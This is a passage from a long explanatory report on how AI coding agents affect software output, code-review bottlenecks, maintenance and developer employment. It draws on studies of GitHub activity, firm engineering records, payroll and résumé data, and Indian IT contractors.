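code doubled:    (½ × 2^−3 + ½)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21
code unlimited:  (0 + ½)^(−1/3) = 2^(1/3) = 1.26
```

The first term disappears in the second line because a huge number raised to the power −3 is almost zero. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and further increases in code add at most another five percentage points.

The equal weights are an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calculates the limits below, also with equal weights.

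| Elasticity | Most that unlimited code can add to output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The calculation also holds people's effort fixed. A programmer who saves ten hours of coding could spend them on review, which would raise output further. The 26% figure leaves out this gain, although Amdahl's law allows for it. Demirer and colleagues call fixing effort a significant simplification, and did it because the full problem has no neat solution.

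### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted one of three kinds of AI tool, to measure how much of the gain in coding is lost before it reaches output. The tools were autocomplete, in 2022, and interactive and autonomous agents, in 2025. Interactive agents work while the developer watches, while autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a pull request.

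The researchers paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool, and used that developer's record from a year earlier. A same-year record would have been less reliable because many people use AI without leaving any public sign of it. Both developers had to be active on the matching date, since people tend to try new tools when they are busy. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Its column for autonomous agents counts only work the agents submitted themselves.

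| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

The paper's headline figures of 180%, 50% and 30% are rounded from the last column, which adds up effects measured on different people in different years. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish them.

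These numbers are averages of each developer's percentage change, which makes the growth in total activity look larger than it was. A developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% rise, while one who goes from 100 to 110 counts as 10%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier activity gives a rise of roughly 70% instead of 109%.

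The gap between commits and releases may also be exaggerated. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because percentage growth from zero is undefined. Of the roughly 57,000 developers who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, 7,335 met that condition. The release figures therefore describe a smaller group than the commit figures do, and they leave out anyone who published a first release thanks to an agent. However, Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrank from stage to stage among both more and less active developers.

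The 20% also varies by tool. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but by about 1% or less among users of Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent. Claude Code's users may be different, since its text-only window tends to attract more experienced programmers.

To check the method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no lasting rise in commits. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging programs, made 23% more commits. Even if the whole Docker effect came from people adopting tools when they were busy, most of the 109% would remain.

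A later version of the study covers more than 500,000 developers and reports increases of 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by an AI system. If these figures are right, the estimate has grown a good deal for commits but not for releases.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

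Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages in between. An elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output best reproduced the pattern. Starting with 228% more lines and applying the formula once per stage gives these predictions.

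| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The formula fits the five results well, but that isn't very surprising because it has two adjustable numbers. In this version, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

The same formula underestimates the gains from agents. It predicts that interactive agents would raise pull requests by 20% and releases by 9%, but the measured gains were 65% and 20%. The researchers explain the difference by noting that agents also help with later stages, such as describing a change and preparing it for review. Gains at a later stage shrink less because fewer stages remain before release. With the same fitted values, doubling the number of pull requests would raise releases by about 25%, far more than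 any amount of extra code at the start would.

So the 0.25 describes autocomplete in 2022. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have found the true production function. It would be a mistake to treat 26% or 9% as a limit on what today's agents can add.

### New apps without more users

More software is reaching the public, but people show little sign of using more of it. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month, then recovered to around 60,000.

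In all three stores, total use of each month's new apps over their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more time to look for apps than before.

This is weak evidence either way about maintenance. The counts include only new apps, so an agent that keeps a ten-year-old banking app working on the latest phones doesn't affect them. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much maintenance happens.

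### Code and completed tasks in 718 firms

Chen and Stratton instead studied work inside companies. The August 2026 version of their paper uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, including code changes, tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, often because security checks, legal approval and small trials took longer at some than at others. Comparing early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all gives a reliable estimate of the tools' effect only if both groups would have followed similar trends without them. The estimate would be biased if firms tended to buy agents just before they would have grown anyway.

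Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. All these increases are well below the GitHub results, partly because they cover everyone at a firm that adopted a tool, including people who never used it.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. A firm resolves an issue once the work is running in the live product. They also counted epics, which are whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant.

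The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, but not a smaller one, so up to two-fifths of the 30% gain in code could have reached finished work. Firms might also have been taking on bigger tasks, which a count of issues would miss. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

The 14 November revision of the paper uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results as 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues. The last result is on the border of statistical significance. It is also above the upper limit in the August version, perhaps because the newer data include better agents. The best current estimate is therefore a modest gain in output, about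 a third of the gain in code.

### The queue for review

Suppose a team writes 45 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 50. Agents raise the number written to 55, an increase of 22%. The reviewers still finish only 50, so merged work rises by 11% and the review queue grows by five every week. As the queue grows, every change waits longer, including those people wrote by hand.

Something like this seems to have happened in the firms. In the August data, average review time rose 49% and comments per pull request rose 35%, according to Pipeline Mag. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%. Since there were also 23% more pull requests, reviewers wrote about two-thirds more comments in total and sent back more than twice as many pull requests.

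The obvious explanation for the doubling in the share of changes that need correcting is that agents submit worse code. More volume alone would make changes wait longer but wouldn't double that share, and the pull requests had not grown noticeably larger. Stricter rules may also contribute. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. On one of the junior engineer's projects, the only person allowed to approve changes could look at them about once a week.

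Woodruff reports that, in the November figures, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the reviews themselves took 58.5% longer.

Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because reviewers have to understand the code. People already familiar with it did 82.8% of the reviews. Firms have mostly moved existing staff from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The 26% calculation leaves out this shift.

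Woodruff had argued that most teams were starting to approve changes without reading them, but he changed his mind after seeing these results. He now thinks slow review is mostly a good sign, because reviewers are catching poor changes before customers get them. If he is right, part of the gap between code and output is code that shouldn't be merged, and faster review wouldn't make it useful.

The pressure on reviewers has probably grown since. Agents opened 17% of the pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40%, or 110 million, in September (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). By August, monthly commits had doubled in four months, and the traffic contributed to an outage at GitHub (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). Many of these changes are in personal projects that have no reviewer,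 so company review queues won't have grown at the same rate.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

By March 2026 nearly 80% of the firms in the Jellyfish data had used AI review tools, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools were used in only 10.8% of pull requests and generated 23.3% of review comments. The slower reviews in that study are therefore not evidence that AI review fails, because most pull requests were reviewed without it.

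The use of AI agents to review AI-written code may be spreading. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review, so it had an interest in the finding that review capacity is a bottleneck.

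CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, offers a reasonable explanation for the strain on code review. Product managers used to discard weak ideas early because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, many weak ideas reach review before anyone rejects them. An AI reviewer that looks for faults in the code wouldn't fix this, because a weak idea can be coded without faults.

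AI review saves time only if it lets people do less work. At the investment company Wealthfront, according to Pipeline Mag, an AI reviewer left no comments on most pull requests. Those changes may have been sound, but if an engineer still reads every one, the AI review adds a step without saving any work. If the tool leaves comments, the developer has to deal with them before the human reviewer adds more.

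The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose tests miss 20 out of 100 faults. A reviewer who catches half of those 20 will let ten through, while a model that has misunderstood the request in the same way as the agent may let through all 20. Separate reviewing agents, as in Bun's port to Rust, probably reduce this risk, but 19 known regressions still got past both those reviewers and the tests.

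For the team with 100 hours of maintenance, AI review would raise the speed-up from 1.22 to 1.29 if it halved the checking, and to 1.37 if it removed it. Review speed matters more in Chen and Stratton's model, which covers more than one round of improvement. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, if review stays at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%.

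Managers will want faster review, but shorter approval times could mean either that review has improved or that people have stopped reading the changes. A firm could find out which by putting a random sample of changes through both AI review and full human review and counting the serious faults each misses.

### Maintenance that the counts leave out

Both studies count finished work in units that suit new features better than maintenance. A library whose maintainers publish on the first of every month will have 12 releases a year, even if agents help them put twice as many fixes into each. Moving the caption program to Pillow 10 might count as one small issue in Jira, or none, even though it stops strangers from overwhelming the website's server.

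Chen and Stratton's check on the length of issues would reveal a shift towards longer tasks, but it could miss a change in the value of the work. A one-hour security update can be worth more than a month spent on a feature that few people use.

Bug reports are a slightly better guide. Woodruff notes that reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, with an estimated change slightly below zero. This suggests that agents didn't make software much worse or much more reliable. But the paper has no data on outages, and a fault fixed today might not have caused trouble for years.

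The uncounted value could also be negative. If a firm adds 30% more lines of code but completes only slightly more tasks, it may just have more code to maintain. A line count doesn't show whether the extra lines are useful tests or needless copies of the same function.

### Whether firms need more time

Firms that adopt a new technology often perform worse at first, then improve. Using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI initially hurt productivity and profits in American manufacturing, mostly in older businesses, and that the gains came later. Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect the larger effects of AI to come from reorganising production, including changing which tasks belong to which job.

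A software firm could reorganise, for example, by teaching more people each part of the code so that changes don't wait for one senior engineer, or by letting agents merge low-risk changes such as documentation without a person's approval. None of this happens in the first few months after a firm buys a tool.

Chen and Stratton's estimate rose between August and November, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that agents improved. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits was stable for months, then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues therefore credit better models more than practice. But their result is about individuals writing code, and switching to a new model doesn't change a company's approval rules.

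### Employment in the same firms

Chen and Stratton found no change in employment that they could attribute to AI, although firms might be expected to employ fewer engineers if agents let them write more code without finishing much more work. They measured each firm's total staff from LinkedIn profiles and its engineers from the number of people active on Jellyfish.

The estimated change in total staff after firms adopted agents was close to zero, and the August version rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. Firms could still have lost a large share of their engineers within that limit. In a firm where one employee in ten is an engineer, losing a quarter of the engineers would reduce total staff by only 2.5%.

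The estimate for engineers is much less precise. It rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the results are consistent with a firm of 100 engineers having lost 13 of them because of agents.

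## Will there be fewer maintenance jobs?

The number of software developers in the United States was still growing in early 2026. But employers have cut back on hiring young people for work that AI can do, and AI is probably part of the reason. Most developers do both maintenance and other software work, so official statistics don't separate the two. Most of the evidence is therefore about developers as a whole, or about office workers in general.

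### Three effects of automation on jobs

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either people or machines. It describes three effects through which automation changes the demand for labour.

The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that machines take over. When an agent moves the caption program to Pillow 10, a programmer no longer has to make the edits. The productivity effect increases the demand for workers. Upgrades now cost less, so the company can afford more of them, and it needs people for the parts that agents can't do, such as deciding what to merge. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun to Rust, for example, created the task of working out translation rules for 64 agents.

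In this theory, automation always reduces the share of income that goes to workers, but the number of jobs can rise or fall. The greatest risk comes from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little money. They give automated customer service as an example. A coding agent would fit the description if companies spent nearly as much on tokens and review as they saved on programming.

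New tasks have not always made up for those lost to automation. From 1947 to 1987, the loss of tasks to automation reduced demand for labour in the US private sector by 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these figures from the share of each industry's income that went to workers. They assume competitive markets, so a loss of bargaining power among workers could look like automation in their results.

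### When cheaper maintenance creates jobs

Companies buy more maintenance when it gets cheaper, and the price elasticity of demand measures how much more. If the elasticity is 1, a 1% fall in price raises the amount bought by about 1%. Price elasticity differs from the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort.

Suppose an upgrade costs a company $100, made up of $90 for programmers' time and $10 for test servers. An agent halves the programmers' time to $45 and adds $5 in tokens, so the cost falls by 40% to $60. With a constant elasticity e, the number of upgrades grows by a factor of 0.6^(−e). Each upgrade needs half as much labour as before, so employment changes by this factor:

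```text
employment = 0.5 × 0.6^(−e)
```

Employment stays the same if the factor is 1:

```text
0.5 × 0.6^(−e) = 1
0.6^(−e) = 2
e = ln 2 / ln(1/0.6) = 0.693 / 0.511 = 1.36
```

Below an elasticity of about 1.36 the company needs fewer programmers, and above it the company needs more.

| Price elasticity | Change in upgrades | Change in programmers' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −50% |
| 0.5 | +29% | −35% |
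| 1 | +67% | −17% |
| 1.36 | +100% | 0% |
| 2 | +178% | +39% |

The threshold is higher than 1 because the cost falls by less than the labour does, which is also why a so-so technology is so bad for jobs. If tokens cost $25 per upgrade instead of $5, the total cost would fall by only 20%, and the elasticity would have to be 3.1 to keep everyone employed.

Halving the labour matches Google's estimate for its identifier migration, but slow review could make the saving much smaller. If agents cut labour by 18%, as they did for the team with 100 hours of maintenance and nine hours of checking, about 8% of the jobs would disappear at an elasticity of 1, rather than 17%.

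The calculation leaves out new tasks. At an elasticity of 1, a company with 100 programmers would need only 83, unless it had enough new work for the other 17, such as writing tests for old programs so that agents can change them safely. Checking each agent's edits wouldn't count as new work, because the calculation already includes that time in the labour per upgrade.

### How much maintenance is waiting

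Nobody seems to have measured the price elasticity of demand for maintenance. It should be higher if companies have a large backlog of work they would do at a lower price. The migrations at Google, Airbnb and Amazon suggest such a backlog exists, but those companies were publicising their successes, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate its total size.

A backlog can also keep people employed for a while and then run out. Suppose a company needs 100 upgrades a year, which keep ten programmers busy, and has postponed another 200. Agents let each programmer do twice as many upgrades. The same ten people can now do the 100 new upgrades and 100 of the old ones each year. After two years the backlog is gone, and five programmers are enough.

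In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) is more optimistic about software as a whole. Output per developer in the US grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers. Bessen concludes that demand is elastic, but these figures don't separate the effect of lower prices from other causes of rising demand, such as the spread of smartphones.

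Bessen also describes how such growth can end. In the 19th century, machines replaced most of the labour needed to make a piece of cloth, but cloth became so much cheaper that textile employment grew for decades. By the mid-20th century people had enough cloth, and lower prices no longer created much demand. Demand for maintenance could level off sooner than demand for new software, because a company may keep wanting new features but needs a given upgrade, such as the move to Pillow 10, only once for each program.

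But agents are also adding to the amount of code that needs maintenance, which would raise demand for maintenance even if its price had no effect. The backlog and the extra code will most likely support maintenance jobs for a few years, with a greater risk of job losses once companies have caught up.

### Developer numbers since 2022

Bessen reports that the US had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number grew by more than 5% a year over that period.

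*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses the same kind of official survey data but finds much slower growth. The number of "coders", meaning people in occupations for which programming is an important skill, grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1% a year afterwards. Both results can be right, because Crane and Soto's group also includes occupations such as computer programmer and database administrator. Bessen notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades, so some of the growth in developers may just be a change of title.

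Trouble in the industries that employ coders doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders as it grew or shrank. The actual number grew more slowly, and they put the slowdown at about three percentage points a year after accounting for changes in industry size. So something changed for coders in particular, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether it was AI.

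Job advertisements from late 2026 give a mixed picture. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, and a 20% fall in employment among young developers. Rachitsky (2026) concludes in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers has stalled, based on job openings at over 9,000 tech companies worldwide and US hiring records. A generally weak job market doesn't explain the stall very well, since openings across the US economy reached 7.7 million in October, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026).

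Job listings are a weaker guide to employment than payrolls because a company can advertise a job without filling it. AI may have made unfilled listings more common by making advertisements easier to write.

### Fewer young people hired

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. The August 2026 version covers payrolls up to June.

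Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

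The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young people in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them. Their employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI rather than use it as an aid.

Developers are among the exposed workers, but leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the results. The study is therefore good evidence of a change in entry-level office work, but only indirect evidence about maintenance.

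The gap may also be smaller nationally than at ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, which include most software firms, and differ mainly for education, health and government. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the 19% calculation with national survey data and gets about 13%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 23%.

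*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using the online résumés of about 66 million US workers. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no such change.

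Again, firms mainly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. The estimated fall is also about 9% when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a shock that hit the whole firm can't explain it. But the adopters employ only 16% of the workers in the data. If juniors make up the same share of workers at adopters as at other firms, a 9% fall at adopters amounts to about 1.4% of all junior jobs, and some of the affected juniors may have found work at other firms.

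The decline began too early for coding agents to be the cause, since agents only became common in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. Junior hiring could recover if those firms expected too much, but it may not if agents have since met those expectations.

Official Danish records up to December 2024 show no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked these records to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Most of the employers had introduced chatbots, and workers reported benefits. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs.

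The early end date doesn't fully explain the difference, because the gap in the ADP data was already large by 2024. The method may explain more of it. The Danish study compares workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with others that didn't, so it would miss a hiring cut that every employer in an occupation made in anticipation of AI. A survey of workers would also miss young people who never got a job. Alternatively, AI may have had less effect on jobs in Denmark than in the US.

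### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Three other changes could each have reduced junior hiring without AI. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were also recovering from a pandemic hiring boom, and a 2022 tax change made software development more expensive.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table covers firms with records going back to 2018 and shows how employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

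| What the comparison allows for | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. But the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that changes in interest rates affect juniors at AI adopters differently from juniors at other firms.

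Education matters much more. Allowing for it halves the gap, and with all three factors included, the result could be due to chance. Pandemic disruption to schools and universities may have left some graduates less prepared. But education may also be how AI affects jobs, because models are good at the written-down knowledge that people learn in courses. In that case, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. An estimate between 9 and 18 points is reasonable.

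Over-hiring explains only part of the decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

The tax change stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that it can't explain their results, since the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. That is a good argument about office workers in general, but an analysis that excludes developers can't show what happened to them. Crane and Soto adjust for differences between industries, but this doesn't rule out the tax change either, because a rule that makes developers more expensive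 would lead a firm to employ fewer of them relative to its other staff. The case that AI is the cause is therefore weaker for software developers than for young office workers as a whole.

### Maintenance sold as a service

Many companies pay contractors to maintain their software, and a fall in the price of maintenance should affect those contractors early. The largest include the Indian firms Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, which have traditionally charged less because they pay lower wages.

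Automation puts jobs at greater risk where wages are low, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, because replacing cheap labour saves less money. Suppose the $100 upgrade costs $35 at an Indian contractor, with $25 for programmers and $10 for servers. Halving the labour and adding $5 in tokens cuts the cost to $27.50, a fall of 21% rather than 40%. The elasticity needed to keep everyone employed rises from 1.36 to about 2.9. The saving from sending the upgrade to India also falls, from $65 to $32.50, so some clients may do the work themselves.

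So far, the Indian firms have not shrunk. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Together they employ well over a million people, so they grew by less than 2%. Das (2026) reports in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* that experts caution the hiring doesn't necessarily mean steady demand has returned.

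Revenue is growing slowly. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) gives these figures for the quarter to September, compared with the quarter before:

| Company | Revenue growth |
|---|---|
| HCLTech | 2.3% |
| Infosys | 1.2% |
| TCS | 0.5% |
| Wipro | 0% |

If prices fall while revenue stays flat, the amount of work customers buy is rising about as fast as prices are falling, an elasticity of about 1. That would be too low to protect jobs in the $100 example. But AI is only one influence on revenue. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) also attributes the weakness to economic uncertainty and political instability abroad. None of these figures separates maintenance from the firms' other services.

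TCS's operating margin stayed at 24% and Infosys's at 21%, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Margins should have risen if the firms had kept most of the savings from AI as profit, so the savings seem to have gone to clients as lower prices or to have covered other rising costs. Lower prices are better for jobs in the long run, because clients buy more only if the price falls.

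Small contracts have suffered more than large ones. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) attributes this to price pressure from AI and cuts in optional spending. But TCS now earns more than 10% of its revenue from AI work, and EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026) cites an analyst who thinks the pressure on prices is easing. Companies define AI revenue differently, however, and some of it may replace revenue from older work for the same clients.

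Growth in coding jobs has already slowed clearly among American contractors. In Crane and Soto's data, coder employment in the industries that rely most on coders grew by about 6% a year before ChatGPT and has been roughly flat since. Growth slowed much less in other industries. About 70% of the coders in the most reliant industries, and about a third of all US coders, work in computer systems design, which is made up largely of software and IT contractors.

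Contractors who maintain legacy systems may be safer for now. They know why an old program works as it does, and agents still lose many of the rules when they rewrite such programs, as Claude Code did with the shopping-mall system. But a successful replacement can end the contract to maintain the old program, so these contractors could have several busy years followed by a sharp fall in work.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

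When a company says it is laying people off because of AI, it may mean that agents now do their work, that managers expect agents to do it soon, or that the company wants to spend the money on AI instead of staff. The layoffs show that the company needs fewer people to produce the same output only if agents already do the work.

Companies also have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI. A firm with falling sales, or one that overhired in the pandemic, may want investors to think it is becoming more efficient. A firm that sells AI tools advertises them by crediting AI for the cuts. Other firms may avoid mentioning AI because it would upset their remaining staff, so companies can understate AI's role as well as overstate it.

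Managers' predictions are no more reliable. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, which run to early 2025, juniors at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, relative to juniors at other firms. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment claims that suggests more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

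Even an accurate list of layoffs would not show how many jobs have been lost. If a company lays off 100 maintenance programmers and hires 80 people to test and review agents' work, the list shows 100 layoffs, but the company has only 20 fewer jobs. Chen and Stratton, who counted staff rather than announcements, found no change in employment that they could attribute to AI. A list of layoffs also leaves out graduates whom companies would otherwise have hired. Those missing hires account for most of the decline in both the payroll and the résumé data.

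## How the work of developers changes

Developers who use agents say they spend less time writing code and more time explaining what they want and checking the result. Records of their work only partly support this. In firms, work has shifted from coding to review, but developers in public projects put about as much effort into coding after adopting agents as before. The change may be hardest on beginners, who understand less of the code they hand to AI, and on open-source maintainers, who have to check what strangers' agents produce.

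### From writing code to checking it

By August 2026, James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, had not written code by hand for at least a year. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026), he says he usually first sees new code in a pull request, then reads it and checks that it works.

The same routine makes another developer unhappy. In *The nature of my job has completely changed*, Smith (2026) describes days of writing requirements, answering the agent's questions, and reading and testing its code. Smith produces working code far faster than before, but four hours of this work feel like six. Smith can't go back to working without agents, because colleagues who use them would get much more done.

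For the caption program, this means telling an agent to support Pillow 10 and keep the caption centred, then opening a finished photo to check where the caption is. The developer no longer has to look up what replaced `getsize`, but needs to know that the caption could be misplaced.

Both accounts are personal, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their work, so logs are more reliable evidence. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of logs from the code editors of 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code but also deleted much more. That fits a job that involves more selecting and correcting, though it doesn't show whose code the developers were deleting.

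*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 developers worked on unfamiliar code with two versions of GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that acts as an agent. The agent cut the average time by 61.7%, but the code was not significantly more correct. With the agent, developers mostly watched the tool instead of working with it.

Supervising several agents at once can also leave developers with less control over their time, as Professor Julian Togelius points out in NYU's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*.

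### What 669 developers did after adopting agents

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (October 2026) used 11 measures of coding, testing and review to compare the work of 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents. The data came from the AIDev collection of pull requests.

Pull request descriptions changed the most, becoming 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing improved somewhat, and coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

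These developers' reviews loosened, but so did the reviews of 228 developers Awan followed in repositories with no agent activity. The change in the first group therefore doesn't by itself show that agents make people careless reviewers.

Suppose the average review shrinks from 100 words to 70 among developers who adopt agents, and from 100 to 72 among those who don't. Comparing adopters before and after would suggest that agents shortened reviews by 30 words. Subtracting the 28-word drop among non-adopters leaves a difference of two words. Awan therefore attributes the looser reviews to a wider trend in software development, and the longer descriptions and extra testing to agents.

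However, some of the 228 may have submitted an agent's work under their own names, in which case the comparison would understate the agents' effect. AI could also be causing the wider trend, for example if developers everywhere now rely on AI review tools and read less themselves. So the study is good evidence that openly adopting an agent didn't make these developers' reviews much looser than other people's, but weaker evidence that AI has nothing to do with looser reviews.

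The improvements are also hard to interpret. An agent can write a long description and a few tests in seconds, so more of both doesn't necessarily mean developers have become more careful. And firms may differ from public projects, since reviews in the firms Chen and Stratton studied became slower, not faster.

### Handing over several steps at once

A developer who gives an agent one step of a job has to explain the step and check the result. Giving the agent two neighbouring steps may take no more explaining or checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build an economic theory on this observation in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They define a "chain" as a run of steps that AI completes before anyone checks the result.

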